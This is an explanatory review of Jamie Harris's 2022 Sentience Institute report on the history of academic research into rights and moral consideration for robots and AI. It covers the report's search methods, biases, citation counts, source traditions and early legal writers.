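# "The History of AI Rights Research": Jamie Harris's 2022 report for the Sentience Institute

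## What is the report, and how was it made?

*The History of AI Rights Research* is a 68-page history of academic writing on whether robots, AI systems and other artificial entities deserve rights or other moral consideration. Jamie Harris, then a researcher at the Sentience Institute, a small American think tank, published it on 6 July 2022 and posted a revised version to the preprint server arXiv on 27 August. It traces this work from science fiction through law and ethics to social psychology. Its main finding is that researchers often seemed unaware of others working on similar questions, even as the literature grew quickly. Harris also asks why the literature grew and what might make it grow more.

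That last question is why the report exists. Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis launched the Sentience Institute in June 2017. They based it on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to help others most (Anthis and Anthis, 2017, *Introducing Sentience Institute*). The institute's mission was to learn how to expand humanity's "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take into account. It started with farmed animals and, according to its summary of its 2021 work, added artificial sentience as a second focus in late 2020. It was a modest operation that reported spending $154,362 over most of 2022.

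*The Importance of Artificial Sentience* (Harris, 2021) argued that future artificial beings might exist in vast numbers and might suffer, but that it was too early to campaign to the general public. It proposed starting with research and with outreach to people who already had related interests and seemed less likely to organise against the idea. The 2022 report carries out part of that plan. In it, Harris calls academic field-building (deliberate work to help a research area grow) a "tractable stepping stone" towards moral circle expansion, and offers lessons to anyone who wants to increase interest in the topic. The Sentience Institute lists the report on its website under "Social Movement Case Study", and its earlier subjects of study included British antislavery and American anti-abortion campaigners.

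So Harris is an interested party and does not hide it. This matters fairly little for the chronology, but somewhat more for Harris's claims about what worked. The people Harris thanks for feedback were also close to the project. They include Jacy Reese Anthis and Joshua Gellers. Gellers's 2020 book on rights for robots is one of Harris's main guides to the legal and environmental background.

### The vocabulary

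Most of the report's definitions come from *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a literature review that Harris wrote with Jacy Reese Anthis in 2021. They use "artificial entity" for any machine, computer, AI, simulation, piece of software or robot that humans or other entities create. They wanted a broader term than "robot", which makes many people picture a humanoid body. The artificial beings they thought most at risk of intense suffering might have no body.

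"Moral consideration" is just as broad. It means giving weight to how an entity is treated, whether through rights, laws, social norms or concern, and it does not require believing that the entity has value in itself. It includes the view of scholars who want protections for robots because they think cruelty to a lifelike machine is bad for the cruel person's character. The 2022 report uses "AI rights" as shorthand for all of this, so a paper can belong to the history of AI rights research without mentioning a legal right.

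A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, and a moral agent is one that can do wrong and be held responsible for it. An adult human is both and a baby is only a patient, while people tend to see robots as agents but hardly as patients. In the appendix to the 2021 review, Sentience Institute summarises a 2018 experiment in which Akechi and colleagues asked 78 people to rate different kinds of entity. Participants gave robots more agency than dogs or human infants, but about as much capacity for experience as rocks. Harris's report is about moral patients, though many of the works it covers also deal with moral agents.

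Sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences. In the literature that Harris and Anthis reviewed, sentience and consciousness were the reasons authors most often gave for moral consideration. Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights or duties in law, and it doesn't require sentience, since companies have it. The philosopher Samir Chopra, for example, dismissed civil rights for robots as "fanciful" in 2010, but in the same article he wanted the law to treat some computer programs as legal agents to protect the people who use them.

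### The 2021 review

In August and September 2020, Harris and Anthis searched Google Scholar and four scholarly databases (Scopus, Web of Science, ScienceDirect and the ACM Digital Library). They used ten sets of search terms. Four were about rights ("robot rights", "machine rights" and so on), three paired moral terms such as "moral patient" with words for machines, and three were about suffering, including "mind crime", meaning harm to minds simulated inside a computer.

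They screened 2,692 results, including duplicates across searches, and kept 294. To qualify, an item had to cover the moral consideration of artificial entities in more than a passing mention, and it had to be an academic article, a book, a conference paper or a piece in a peer-reviewed magazine. They excluded blog posts, newspaper columns and papers only about whether machines can be moral agents.

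The screening was less exhaustive than the total suggests. The ten Google Scholar searches returned 12,221 hits, and Harris and Anthis looked at no more than the first 200 for each, or 1,538 in all. One search, for "moral consideration" or "moral concern" together with robots, machines or AI, had 8,690 hits, so they saw about 2% of them. Google Scholar lists the results it ranks as most relevant first, which makes it less likely that they missed relevant work. They also applied a broad standard of relevance. The appendix includes a survey of 647 Slovak citizens that had no questions directly about robot rights, and a paper mostly about who pays for damage caused by robots.

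Of the 294 items, 28% had a philosopher or ethicist as lead author, 17% a lawyer, 10% a computer scientist or engineer, 10% a communication or media scholar, and 7% a psychologist. The authors worked in 43 countries, but the United States accounted for 36% of the items and the United Kingdom for 15%. The Netherlands accounted for 7%, Australia for 5%, and Germany for 4%.

Those national shares may be skewed, because every search term was in English. Harris acknowledges that this probably led to a "vast underrepresentation" of work in other languages, and that it also affects the history. The searches found only one book wholly on the topic, *Robot Rights* (2018) by the philosopher of technology David Gunkel, who discusses German publications that Harris saw cited nowhere else. Harris also found very little by Asian scholars, although Western authors in the same literature write about Asian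 religion and philosophy. The finding that researchers overlooked one another therefore applies to people who publish in English, and we don't know what any work in Japanese or Korean would add.

Harris and Anthis also scored each author's position on a scale from 1 (argues forcefully against moral consideration) to 5 (argues forcefully for it, for instance by saying artificial beings deserve it now). The 192 items they could score averaged 3.8. In the 2021 essay, Harris adds that scores had no correlation with publication date (r = 0.006), so the growing literature was not becoming more sympathetic. Computer scientists and engineers averaged only 2.6.

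The figure of 3.8 does not measure the opinion of academics in general because, as Harris and Anthis point out, people who find the idea of robot rights silly mostly do not write papers about it. Their best example of a critical paper that the searches missed is Joanna Bryson's "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), which had 183 citations but used different words. It is among the bluntest arguments against moral consideration. They also note a bias in the other direction, since scholars who think the subject absurd may be keener than most to attack it in print.

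The search results were also an early hint of the history's main theme. Of the items that the "rights" terms found, 31% also appeared under the "moral" terms, but only three of the 25 items (12%) that the "suffering" terms found appeared under either of the other two headings. At the very least, people worried about suffering simulations were using different language from people worried about legal rights for robots. *Science and Engineering Ethics* published the review in August 2021, and in it Harris and Anthis called for more in-depth ethical research.

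### From a list to a history

For the 2022 report, Harris started from the review's list and followed citations backwards through the reference lists of the important items and forwards through Google Scholar's "Cited by" button, which shows later works that cite a given one. Following citations can turn up papers like Bryson's, or remarks by philosophers in the 1960s, that a search for "robot rights" would miss.

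Nobody could repeat the search exactly, because Harris applied no strict rules for including or excluding an item, only a set of features that made a close reading more likely. Harris often made the first decision from the title, sometimes with the abstract. Harris admits that this must have missed some publications whose titles don't mention the relevant discussion, and that "Cited by" leaves out some works that do cite the item in question. The first problem seems more serious, because much of the early writing on the subject consists of a few paragraphs inside a paper about something else, which a filter on titles is most likely to miss.

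Harris then sorted the material into twelve strands, forming the categories while reading. Harris chose not to test the history against sociologists' theories of how new intellectual movements form, which list factors to look for. That is reasonable for a first history, but it means the strands reflect one reader's judgment. The finding that authors in different strands rarely cite each other also carries some risk of circularity, because Harris grouped authors partly by whom they cite. It is not just an artefact of the sorting, though, because Harris reports that authors within several strands also rarely cited each other, including the first writers on legal rights for machines.

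Missing citations pose a harder problem, because Harris infers intellectual influence almost entirely from what authors cite or mention. The report gives a case where this plainly goes wrong. Mark Coeckelbergh and Johnny Hartz Søraker were both in the philosophy department at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, developing new "relational" accounts of the moral standing of machines, on which standing depends on an entity's relations with others as well as its inner properties. Neither cites or acknowledges the other's work, though it is hard to believe that two colleagues with such similar projects had never heard of each other's. As Harris says, nobody can know why a particular citation is missing, because authors forget things and also have an incentive to make their work look new by leaving out whatever overlaps with it.

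Citations can also suggest influence where there was none. An author may think of an idea alone, then search the literature for context and cite papers that had no part in it. Or an author may cite a field's classics to reassure a journal that readers will be interested. Harris concedes all of this. The safer form of the main finding is that these researchers did not cite one another, which anyone can check. In many cases they plausibly did not know of one another, but in some they probably did. Harris's wording, that they "seemed to be unaware", is about as strong as the evidence allows. Sentience Institute's summary of 2022 is more cautious, reporting "surprisingly little cross-citation" until the 2010s.

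### Counting names

To supplement the narrative with numbers, Harris found the full text of 270 of the 294 items (92%) and searched the PDFs for names, titles and phrases. Harris then counted how many items contained each keyword at least once.

Harris excludes an author's own papers when calculating the share of items that name that author, because those papers don't show influence on other people. For example, Gunkel's name appears in 87 of the 270 items, but he wrote 14 of them. Subtracting those 14 from both numbers leaves 73 of 256 items, or 28.5%, compared with 32.2% before the correction.

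The correction is sensible, but another bias remains. "Robot rights" was one of the search phrases used to build the collection, and it is also the title of Gunkel's book. Google Scholar searches full texts, including reference lists, so citing the book made a paper more likely to be found. Papers still had to pass the screening for relevance, but Gunkel's 28.5% is probably a little high compared with the figures for authors whose titles use other words.

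Harris also says that nobody checked whether individual hits referred to the intended person or idea. This matters more for some keywords than for others, as a few of the counts show.

| Keyword | Items (of 270) | Share | What else it could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 216 | 80.0% | Any passing mention of animals |
| Conscious | 176 | 65.2% | "A conscious decision" |
| Environment | 171 | 63.3% | A robot's surroundings, a software environment |
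| Singer | 107 | 39.6% | P. W. Singer, who writes about military robots, as well as the animal ethicist Peter Singer |
| "Environmental ethics" | 49 | 18.1% | Very little |
| Putnam | 24 | 8.9% | The publisher Putnam, in a reference list |
| "Should Trees Have Standing" | 13 | 4.8% | Nothing: it is the title of one legal article |

The three rows on the environment show how much the result depends on the keyword. Nearly two thirds of the literature seems to involve environmental thought if the keyword is "environment", but under a fifth does if it is "environmental ethics". The article that first proposed legal rights for nature appears in one item out of twenty. Counts of exact titles and unusual surnames are the most reliable, but even a match there means only that an author mentioned something, perhaps once, in a footnote, to disagree with it.

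## Which bodies of thought does the report say the field grew from?

Harris starts with four traditions, which are science fiction, the philosophy of artificial consciousness, environmental ethics and animal ethics. Only some of the fiction was meant to explore how people should treat machines, though a few leading thinkers in these traditions noticed that their ideas might apply to machines. Academics who later addressed the question directly, mostly from the 1980s onwards, often drew on one or more of these traditions, even when they did not cite each other.

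### Robots in fiction and in 1960s philosophy

The idea of rights for robots is as old as the word "robot". Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word, which comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, a "Humanity League" objects to the exploitation of the robots, who eventually revolt against their makers. Academics still refer to fiction when they write about the subject. Harris found the phrase "science fiction" in 37.4% of the 270 searchable items and Isaac Asimov's name in 26.3%, though *R.U.R.* itself appeared in only 7.0%. These figures don't measure how much fiction shaped anyone's views, since many of the films and novels on Harris's list, such as *Star Wars*, mainly supply familiar examples of robots.

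Philosophers and AI pioneers raised the question in *Dimensions of Mind* (1960), the proceedings of a conference at New York University. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote there that complex machines raise "the fundamental paradox of slavery". An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but a more intelligent slave will insist more on doing things its own way. Today we would probably call this a problem of AI control. Wiener did not mean cruelty, because he did not expect anyone to feel responsible for a machine's welfare.

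The philosopher Michael Scriven was more interested in whether a robot could feel. He thought Alan Turing's test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human by their answers, was too simple to settle that. He proposed teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking it whether it had feelings or was a person. The first robot to answer "Yes" would qualify as a person. But an honest robot could still be mistaken about itself, particularly if it had learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. Scriven also foresaw "Societies for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots". Another contributor, Watanabe, objected that a machine made of protein might be conscious but one made of vacuum tubes and transistors could not be. He offered no proof except "well-disciplined common sense".

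In 1964 Hilary Putnam, another philosopher at the same conference, wrote the remark that later authors quote most. He was using robots as a borderline case to clarify how we talk about human minds. But he warned that the puzzle might become the problem of the "civil rights of robots" much sooner than people expected, because robots might one day exist and argue that they were alive and conscious.

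Few philosophers wrote about this at length for decades, although they kept arguing about whether machines could be conscious. Daniel Dennett argued in 1971 that some physical systems are so complex that we can predict them only by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires, and later writers often cite him in support of machine consciousness. John Searle replied to such optimism in 1980 with the "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The person produces fluent answers without understanding them, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program need not understand anything either.

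Steve Torrance, a philosopher of AI, argued in 1984 that a machine that only imitated pain, however well, "would not be adding to the sum total of misery in the universe", whereas one that behaved identically but really was in agony would be. On this view, we have to know what is going on inside a machine before we can know what we owe it. Much of the later disagreement is over whether that is the right condition.

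Some authors came to the moral question from simpler cases. In "Should Vegetarians Play Video Games?" (2000), Matthew Elton argued that game characters, like animals, engage in "cognition" and strive to stay alive, and that these two capacities merit moral consideration. In 2013, Thomas Metzinger concluded more cautiously that nobody should create conscious machines, because they might suffer.

### Nature and animals

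Environmental and animal ethicists both attacked the assumption that only humans count morally, but they moved the boundary to different places.

In "Should Trees Have Standing?" (1972), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving legal rights to "the natural environment as a whole". A US Supreme Court justice cited the article in a dissent that same year. If a river can have rights, then a mind is not required, which seems to make rights possible for machines too. Stone was lukewarm about that idea. In 1987 he used AI as an example of an entity without feelings or interests, though he thought a legal guardian might still speak for it. Anne Gerdes, Mark Coeckelbergh and others later adapted his title for *Should Robots Have Standing*, a collection of articles on the moral and legal status of social robots.

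Paul Taylor, who argued that every living thing deserves respect, gave a clearer reason for leaving machines out. He held that a tree has a good of its own because things can go well or badly for it regardless of what anyone wants from it, whereas things go "well" for a chess computer only insofar as it serves human ends. But he allowed that engineers might someday build machines whose inner workings closely parallel the human brain and nervous system, and thought it best "to have an open mind" about them. In 1994 Frederik Kaufman argued that environmental ethicists must either accept that machines have interests, as plants and ecosystems supposedly do, or concede that having interests requires a mind, which would exclude plants too. Joshua Gellers argues that an environmental ethics that values only living things excludes machines, but one that values whole ecosystems, including their non-living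 parts, might include them.

Animal ethicists mostly based moral consideration on the capacity to suffer, which excludes trees and present-day robots but would include a robot that could feel pain. Richard Ryder, a British psychologist who campaigned against animal experiments, said in 1992 that every individual capable of pain has rights, and he included "the artificial machines of the future" among them. Peter Singer, the best-known philosopher of animal liberation, wrote with Agata Sagan in 2009 that our treatment of animals gives us no reason to be confident that we would recognise sentient robots as beings whose interests matter.

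Four in five of the items mention animals, but Harris found the phrase "animal rights" in only 32.6%. Authors disagree about whether comparing machines to animals helps. The comparison works best for someone who already accepts that a machine could suffer, which Dennett's and Searle's readers dispute.

### The transhumanists and their successors

A few writers, from Sam Lehman-Wilzig in 1981 to Lawrence Solum in 1992, asked what legal status computers might have. During the same period, futurists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected AI to overtake human intelligence in the early 21st century, which would make the question urgent. Many of these futurists became associated with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limitations. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that discussion of machines' legal rights would be growing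 by 2029 and that their basic rights would be settled by 2099.

People who predicted conscious machines were not always concerned for them. Peter Asaro, reviewing a later book by Moravec, complained that Moravec wanted to keep robots enslaved while claiming they would be as conscious and sensitive as humans. But the World Transhumanist Association, formed in 1998, committed itself in its Transhumanist Declaration to "the well-being of all sentience", including that of "artificial intellects". In a later survey of its members, 70% supported human rights for robots that think and feel like humans and pose no threat to them. Harris suggests that this concern may come from a broadly utilitarian outlook like Singer's, in which the capacity to suffer is enough for a being to have interests.

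The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early transhumanist, added a concern for simulated minds. He argued in 2003 that a future civilisation with enormous computing power could run so many conscious simulations that most minds like ours would be simulated. If so, whoever runs a simulation could end many lives by switching it off. Bostrom and colleagues later used "mind crime" for the killing of sentient simulations, and other authors applied the term to any suffering the simulations experience while they run. In 2011, Brian Tomasik, a software engineer and researcher, extended the concern to "suffering subroutines", processes inside a larger program that might themselves be able to suffer. His writing inspired an advocacy website called People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners and influenced research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent suffering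 on a vast scale.

These ideas matter a lot to effective altruists (the Sentience Institute included) but barely reached the rest of the literature. "Mind crime" appears in 4.8% of the items, even though Harris and Anthis used the phrase as a search term to build the collection. On Google Scholar, Harris found only 20 items containing "suffering subroutines", and at least half appeared to be by Tomasik or others associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk. Bostrom's name appears in 26.6% of the items, but academics also cite him for his work on existential risk and superintelligence.

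### Floridi's information ethics

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a theory in which a machine can matter morally without being conscious or even sophisticated. In a 1999 paper he observed that medical ethics, bioethics and environmental ethics had each widened the class of beings that can be wronged, but that even the widest of them remained biased against lifeless things and artefacts. He wanted to lower the requirement for moral standing to something every entity shares, and chose existence as a structured body of information. He defined what is bad as entropy, meaning the destruction or corruption of information. In his theory, any information entity is therefore "the centre of a minimal moral claim".

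Floridi's example is a boy who amuses himself at a dump by smashing the windscreens of abandoned cars. Nobody owns the cars or is hurt, yet many people feel that the boy is doing something wrong. Floridi thinks this is wrong because the boy shows no respect for the objects themselves and pointlessly increases entropy. But one could explain the same reaction by what the habit does to the boy's character, so the example doesn't give much support to information ethics in particular. The theory also has strange consequences. Mikko Siponen, one of the few early authors to apply it, read it as implying that anti-virus software may be wrong because it shows too little respect for the virus.

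Philip Brey agreed in 2008 that some non-humans can be wronged, but found no convincing argument that everything in existence has intrinsic value. He argued that an object has intrinsic value only if some property gives it that value. Rationality and the ability to suffer are commonly proposed as such properties, and Brey thought Floridi would have to show why being an information object also qualifies. Tony Doyle argued in 2010 that Floridi had given no good reason to extend moral concern beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences.

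Floridi did not turn out to be an ally of robot rights either. In 2017, after proposals to give some robots legal personhood, he wrote in the *Financial Times* that speculating about whether to liberate robots was "distracting and irresponsible". He recommended Roman law, under which the owner of a slave was liable for any damage the slave did. Harris wonders whether he had changed his mind or had always meant the claim to be very small. The second reading fits the theory well. If an advanced robot has only the claim that a scrapped car has, that claim will lose to almost any human interest. (Floridi did allow in 1999 that "full-AI robots" would have greater dignity.)

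Floridi's influence is large for someone with so few followers. His name appears in 30.0% of the items. Harris and Anthis classed only five of their 294 items as using information ethics, but those five had 17% of all citations, excluding one very heavily cited book by Bostrom.

### Coeckelbergh, Gunkel and the relational turn

Floridi, Singer and Torrance disagree about which property matters, but they all start by asking what kind of thing the machine is. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel rejected that starting point. In 2010 Coeckelbergh argued that theories based on an entity's properties require knowledge of its inner life that we don't have, and that they postpone the question to the far future or to science fiction. He proposed looking instead at how a robot's features appear to people within a concrete relationship, and at the society around that relationship. This approach could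 justify "some degree of moral consideration" for some existing social robots.

Gunkel reached this view through Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that ethics begins in the encounter with another being, before we know what that being is. In *The Machine Question* (2012), Gunkel criticised the practice of granting or denying beings moral consideration according to their individual qualities. His later book *Robot Rights* makes the same case at greater length. Others had similar ideas at about the same time. Johnny Hartz Søraker drew on East Asian views of the world as a web of relationships, and the roboticist Brian Duffy wrote in 2006 that, for social purposes, whether a machine has free will matters less than whether it appears to.

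Relational ethics can be applied without first solving the problem of consciousness. Its weak point is the case that worried Tomasik, a suffering subroutine. The subroutine has no face and no relationship with anyone, so people who start from how things appear to them could easily overlook it, yet they might give moral consideration to a cheerful-looking plastic toy. Relational ethics still became one of the larger camps in the literature, with 8% of the items and 10% of the citations in Harris and Anthis' count.

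### What people do to robots

If moral standing depends partly on how machines appear to us, it matters how people respond to them. Researchers in human-computer and human-robot interaction had been studying this for several years, mostly for other reasons.

In *Hardware companions* (2003), Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman analysed 6,438 posts from online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. They found that 60% of members talked about AIBO as having mental states and 59% described social rapport with it, but according to Harris only 12% affirmed that it had moral standing. Even that figure overstates the support, because "moral standing" included holding AIBO responsible for its actions, which would make it a moral agent. Only 3% said that it had rights or should have them. The members were AIBO enthusiasts, so these percentages would probably have been lower among the general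 public.

Children seem more willing to grant robots standing. Freier (2008), in *Children attribute moral standing to a personified agent*, tested whether children distinguish between breaking a convention and doing a moral wrong when judging how an artificial character is treated. Freier interviewed 60 children and, as Harris reports, found that they were significantly more likely to see an act against the character as a moral violation if the character could express harm and claim its own rights. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, similarly found across three studies with 415 participants that children generally thought robots had moral standing and mental lives. With age, though, they tended to deny that robots could feel and granted them less moral standing.

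Two teams borrowed a harsher method from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In the 1960s Milgram told volunteers to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The volunteers did not know that the learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the version where the learner sat close by, 40% went all the way to 450 volts.

Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, repeated Milgram's experiment with a robot as the learner. The robot shook its arms, begged the volunteer to stop and complained that its circuits could not handle the voltage. The experimenter urged volunteers who wanted to quit to go on, up to three times. All 20 volunteers went to the maximum of 450 volts, although they showed compassion for the robot. The team concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans. That is very likely true, but the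 experiment is a weak measure of the difference. The researchers ran no human condition and instead compared students and staff at a Dutch technical university with Milgram's American volunteers from four decades earlier. Because everyone reached the maximum, it is also impossible to tell from the result how reluctant they were.

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, used a virtual woman and measured reluctance much better. They wanted to find out whether people respond to a virtual situation as if it were real, so that psychologists could study extreme situations without hurting anyone. All 34 participants knew that the woman was not real; 23 saw and heard her protest, and 11 only read her answers as text. Everyone in the text group gave all 20 shocks, compared with 17 of the 23 who could see her. Twelve of those 23 said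 that they had wanted to stop, compared with one in the text group. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 78 near the end, and two admitted stressing the right answer to help her.

Slater and colleagues had told participants that they could leave at any time, so the two studies don't show that people pity virtual women more than robots. The virtual study does show that a visible, protesting character can cause real distress in people who don't believe they are harming anyone. Torrance would say that this distress has no bearing on what we owe the character, while Coeckelbergh treats it as part of the evidence. In a 2020 experiment with videos of abuse, Christoph Bartneck and Merel Keijsers found that people condemned it equally whether the victim was a human or a robot. Bartneck took a third position, commenting that a robot would not care if someone ripped off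 its arm, but that we should be gentle with robots because cruelty reflects badly on us.

Psychologists supplied an explanation for these mixed reactions. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had 2,040 people compare 13 characters, two at a time, on mental capacities such as feeling pain. The characters included a baby, a frog, God, a dead woman and a sociable robot called Kismet. The ratings fell along two dimensions, which Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* summarises as "experience", covering hunger, fear, pain and joy, and "agency", covering self-control, memory, planning and thought. The researchers linked agency to responsibility and experience to rights. If people credit robots with as little experience as Akechi and colleagues found, it makes sense that someone can chat to AIBO as a companion without thinking it has rights.

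Harris could not tell from the short paper in *Science* why the team had included a robot. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) offers a clue. In it, Kurt Gray lists "Can robots ever have moral worth?" among the questions that depend on these perceptions. Researchers still use the two dimensions. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) applies them to several kinds of AI and examines how perceived experience affects the moral standing people give these systems.

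### The 2010s and the arrival of opponents

By the mid-2010s, Harris writes, nobody could reasonably claim that the topic was still untouched, and new papers usually cited at least one of these bodies of work. Some authors began to combine them. Gellers brought together legal, environmental and relational arguments in his 2020 book, and experimenters designed studies around questions philosophers had raised. John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", also from 2020, holds that a robot can have significant moral status if it behaves roughly like other beings that have it. This is a more practical answer to Scriven's question, though anyone who accepts Searle's argument will reject it.

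Open opposition grew over the same decade. Before 2010 a few authors had argued against moral consideration for machines, but most sceptics ignored the idea, and the founders of machine ethics left it out of their field. In 2010 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson published "Robots Should Be Slaves". She argued that people own robots and decide what they are like, so we have no need to build robots to which we would owe anything. In her view, describing robots as persons dehumanises real people and encourages us to put resources and responsibility in the wrong place. The comparison with slavery goes back at least to Čapek's play, but Bryson used it to argue for keeping robots as servants. Her name appears in 19.5% of the items.

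Bryson's argument rests largely on how treating robots as persons would affect humans. A year earlier, David Levy, who writes about human relationships with robots, had started from the same concern but reached the opposite conclusion, that we should treat conscious robots well because mistreating them might affect how we treat each other. Their disagreement is therefore partly about human psychology, and experiments could in principle help settle it. The AIBO posts and the Milgram studies don't, because they recorded how people reacted to a machine but not how those people treated anyone afterwards.

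## What held the research back, and what made it grow?

In 2007 the philosopher Petersen called the ethics of robot servants "strangely neglected". Harris points out that Petersen had missed most of the legal, transhumanist and information-ethics writing on the subject. By then, lawyers and futurists had been discussing the legal status of machines for about 25 years, mostly without citing each other.

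### The early legal writers

Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a political scientist, published the earliest of these articles in the journal *Futures* in 1981. Half of it is about the threats that powerful AI might pose to people, and the other half sets out possible legal positions for a robot, from property to an entity fully responsible for its own acts. Lehman-Wilzig worked through existing law on defective products, dangerous animals, slaves, children and adults with "diminished capacity". He wanted to know how society should adjust to AI, and expressed no moral concern for the machines.

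Marshal Willick, a practising attorney, went further in *AI Magazine* in 1983. He expected courts to acknowledge computers as persons, perhaps soon, and thought that once a machine duplicated human abilities perfectly, treating it differently might be "mere prejudice". Two years later, the lawyer Robert Freitas wrote in *Student Lawyer* that the law treated robots as inanimate property, and that this might have to change as robots multiplied and people fought over who was liable for them. In 1988, Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, planners with the Hawaii court system, saw a strong possibility that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years. They faced "constant cynicism" from colleagues, and they worried that robots might come to suffer. They also quoted Lehman-Wilzig at length, so there was some connection between the early writers.

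*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), by the law professor Lawrence Solum, cited none of these four articles. Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property on someone else's behalf, and whether an AI should have the constitutional rights of a person for its own sake. When Harris checked Google Scholar, Solum's article had 628 citations, compared with 78 for Lehman-Wilzig's and 82 for McNally and Inayatullah's.

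Harris first guesses that the reason is status. Solum was a legal academic writing in a mainstream law review, and none of the other four articles had either advantage. The North Carolina Law Review published the piece in 1992, in the same issue as articles on telephone companies and the First Amendment and on appeals over evidence, so lawyers with no interest in robots could come across it. Harris thinks Willick's legal credentials came closest to Solum's, but Willick's article appeared in a magazine about AI and attracted few citations. This suggests that the venue mattered more than the author's standing, although the comparison involves only two articles.

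Harris also thinks it helped that Solum tied the question to general problems in law, such as what makes anything a legal person, and discussed liability alongside rights. Citations of another practising lawyer, Curtis Karnow, provide some evidence for this. Karnow proposed legal status for "electronic personalities" in 1994 and wrote separately about liability in 1996, and the liability article has nearly three times as many citations. This evidence also counts against timing as the main explanation, since Karnow wrote after Solum but the two Karnow articles together have only about a third as many citations as Solum's.

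Harris also does not think that "legal personhood" simply sounded more urgent than "rights of robots". Lehman-Wilzig's wording was similar to Solum's, and Solum concedes in the abstract of *Legal personhood for artificial intelligences* that the question was "only theoretical" at the time.

Solum's 628 citations exaggerate the article's influence on AI rights research. Many of the citing articles are about intellectual property or liability, and Harris found that works mainly about ethics rarely cited Solum until many years later. Solum's name appears in 10.0% of the searchable items from the 2021 review, against 4.1% for Inayatullah and 2.6% for Lehman-Wilzig, a much smaller lead than the eightfold gap in citations. Over half of Solum's citations date from 2018 to 2021. Some later legal writers built directly on the article. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, in a Georgetown law and technology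 journal, starts from Solum's two thought experiments.

These authors' failure to cite each other probably held the field back a little, but most of them also stopped writing about the subject. Lehman-Wilzig and Freitas each wrote one article on it. Willick wrote one article and a conference version of it. Solum wrote more about AI and law, but never again specifically about rights for machines. Even if they had all cited each other, nobody would have been working on the question for long.

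Freitas moved into nanotechnology. Nick Bostrom cited his work on nanobots and space exploration, and thanked him in the 2003 paper on simulated minds, but did not cite his article on robot rights. In 1987 the information scientist Chris Fields argued that very intelligent computers were more than "mere" tools. Although several authors responded in the same journal, *Social Epistemology*, none of their articles collected many citations.

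### Machine ethics leaves the question out

The new field of machine ethics might have included research on AI rights. In 2004 the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop in San Jose. They defined the field as concerned with how machines behave towards human users and other machines, and mentioned only in passing that "a few people" had been interested in how humans ought to treat machines. David Gunkel later credited the paper with launching machine ethics.

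J. Storrs Hall had already taken a similar approach in "Ethics for Machines" (2000). He observed that people have never thought they had moral duties to machines, or that machines had moral duties to them, but he then wrote only about the duties machines might have. Gianmarco Veruggio limited his 2006 "roadmap" for roboethics, the ethics of designing, developing and using intelligent machines, in much the same way.

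Peter Asaro objected that year, in the same volume as one of Veruggio's papers. He argued that robot ethics should cover how people treat robots, as well as the ethics built into robots and the ethics of the people who design and use them. Others ignored the boundary. At a 2005 symposium on machine ethics, Steve Torrance asked whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights should one day extend to humanoid robots, and another speaker, Calverley, discussed the legal status of machines. Neither seems to have argued that the topic belonged in machine ethics, but the organisers accepted their papers.

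The exclusion was real but not strictly enforced. Harris suggests that it may explain why so many later authors complained of neglect, and that AI rights research might have picked up much earlier if people in neighbouring fields had pursued the question. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. The exclusion also gave at least one critic, Gunkel, something to attack. He cited Hall's essay in at least seven publications, which leads Harris to suspect that the essay helped start Gunkel's interest in the topic.

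### When did the growth begin?

Harris and Anthis plotted the running total of items in their 2021 review and concluded that academic interest was growing exponentially. In the 2022 report, Harris puts the start of that growth somewhere between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. He accepts or doubts several explanations according to whether they fit that timing.

A running total doesn't show clearly when growth started, because it rises even if authors publish the same number of papers every year. Sentience Institute's appendix to the review dates all 294 items, so readers can count them by year.

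| Years | Items | Average per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2004 | 14 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 2005–2010 | 32 | 5.3 | 46 |
| 2011–2015 | 65 | 13 | 111 |
| 2016–2017 | 44 | 22 | 155 |
| 2018–2019 | 90 | 45 | 245 |
| 2020 (to August or September) | 49 | – | 294 |

Most of the growth that needs explaining happened later than Harris says. The running total more than tripled between the end of 2004 and the end of 2010, but each of those six years produced between four and six items, with no upward trend. Yearly output only began a sustained rise in 2011 or 2012, and the biggest jump came in 2018. Harris's date has some basis, since output stepped up around 2005 from about two items a year, but these numbers are tiny.

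Output was flat in the years just after the founders of machine ethics left the question out, which is consistent with the exclusion having done some harm. But this doesn't show that it did, since output had been even lower before.

The counts probably exaggerate the growth, because the searches were worse at finding older work. The review includes only one item from 1981 to 1992, by McNally and Inayatullah, and missed work by Lehman-Wilzig, Willick, Freitas and Solum. This should matter less when comparing 2010 with 2019, because by 2010 authors were already using the searched phrases, such as "robot rights", in their titles.

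### Did a few authors start it?

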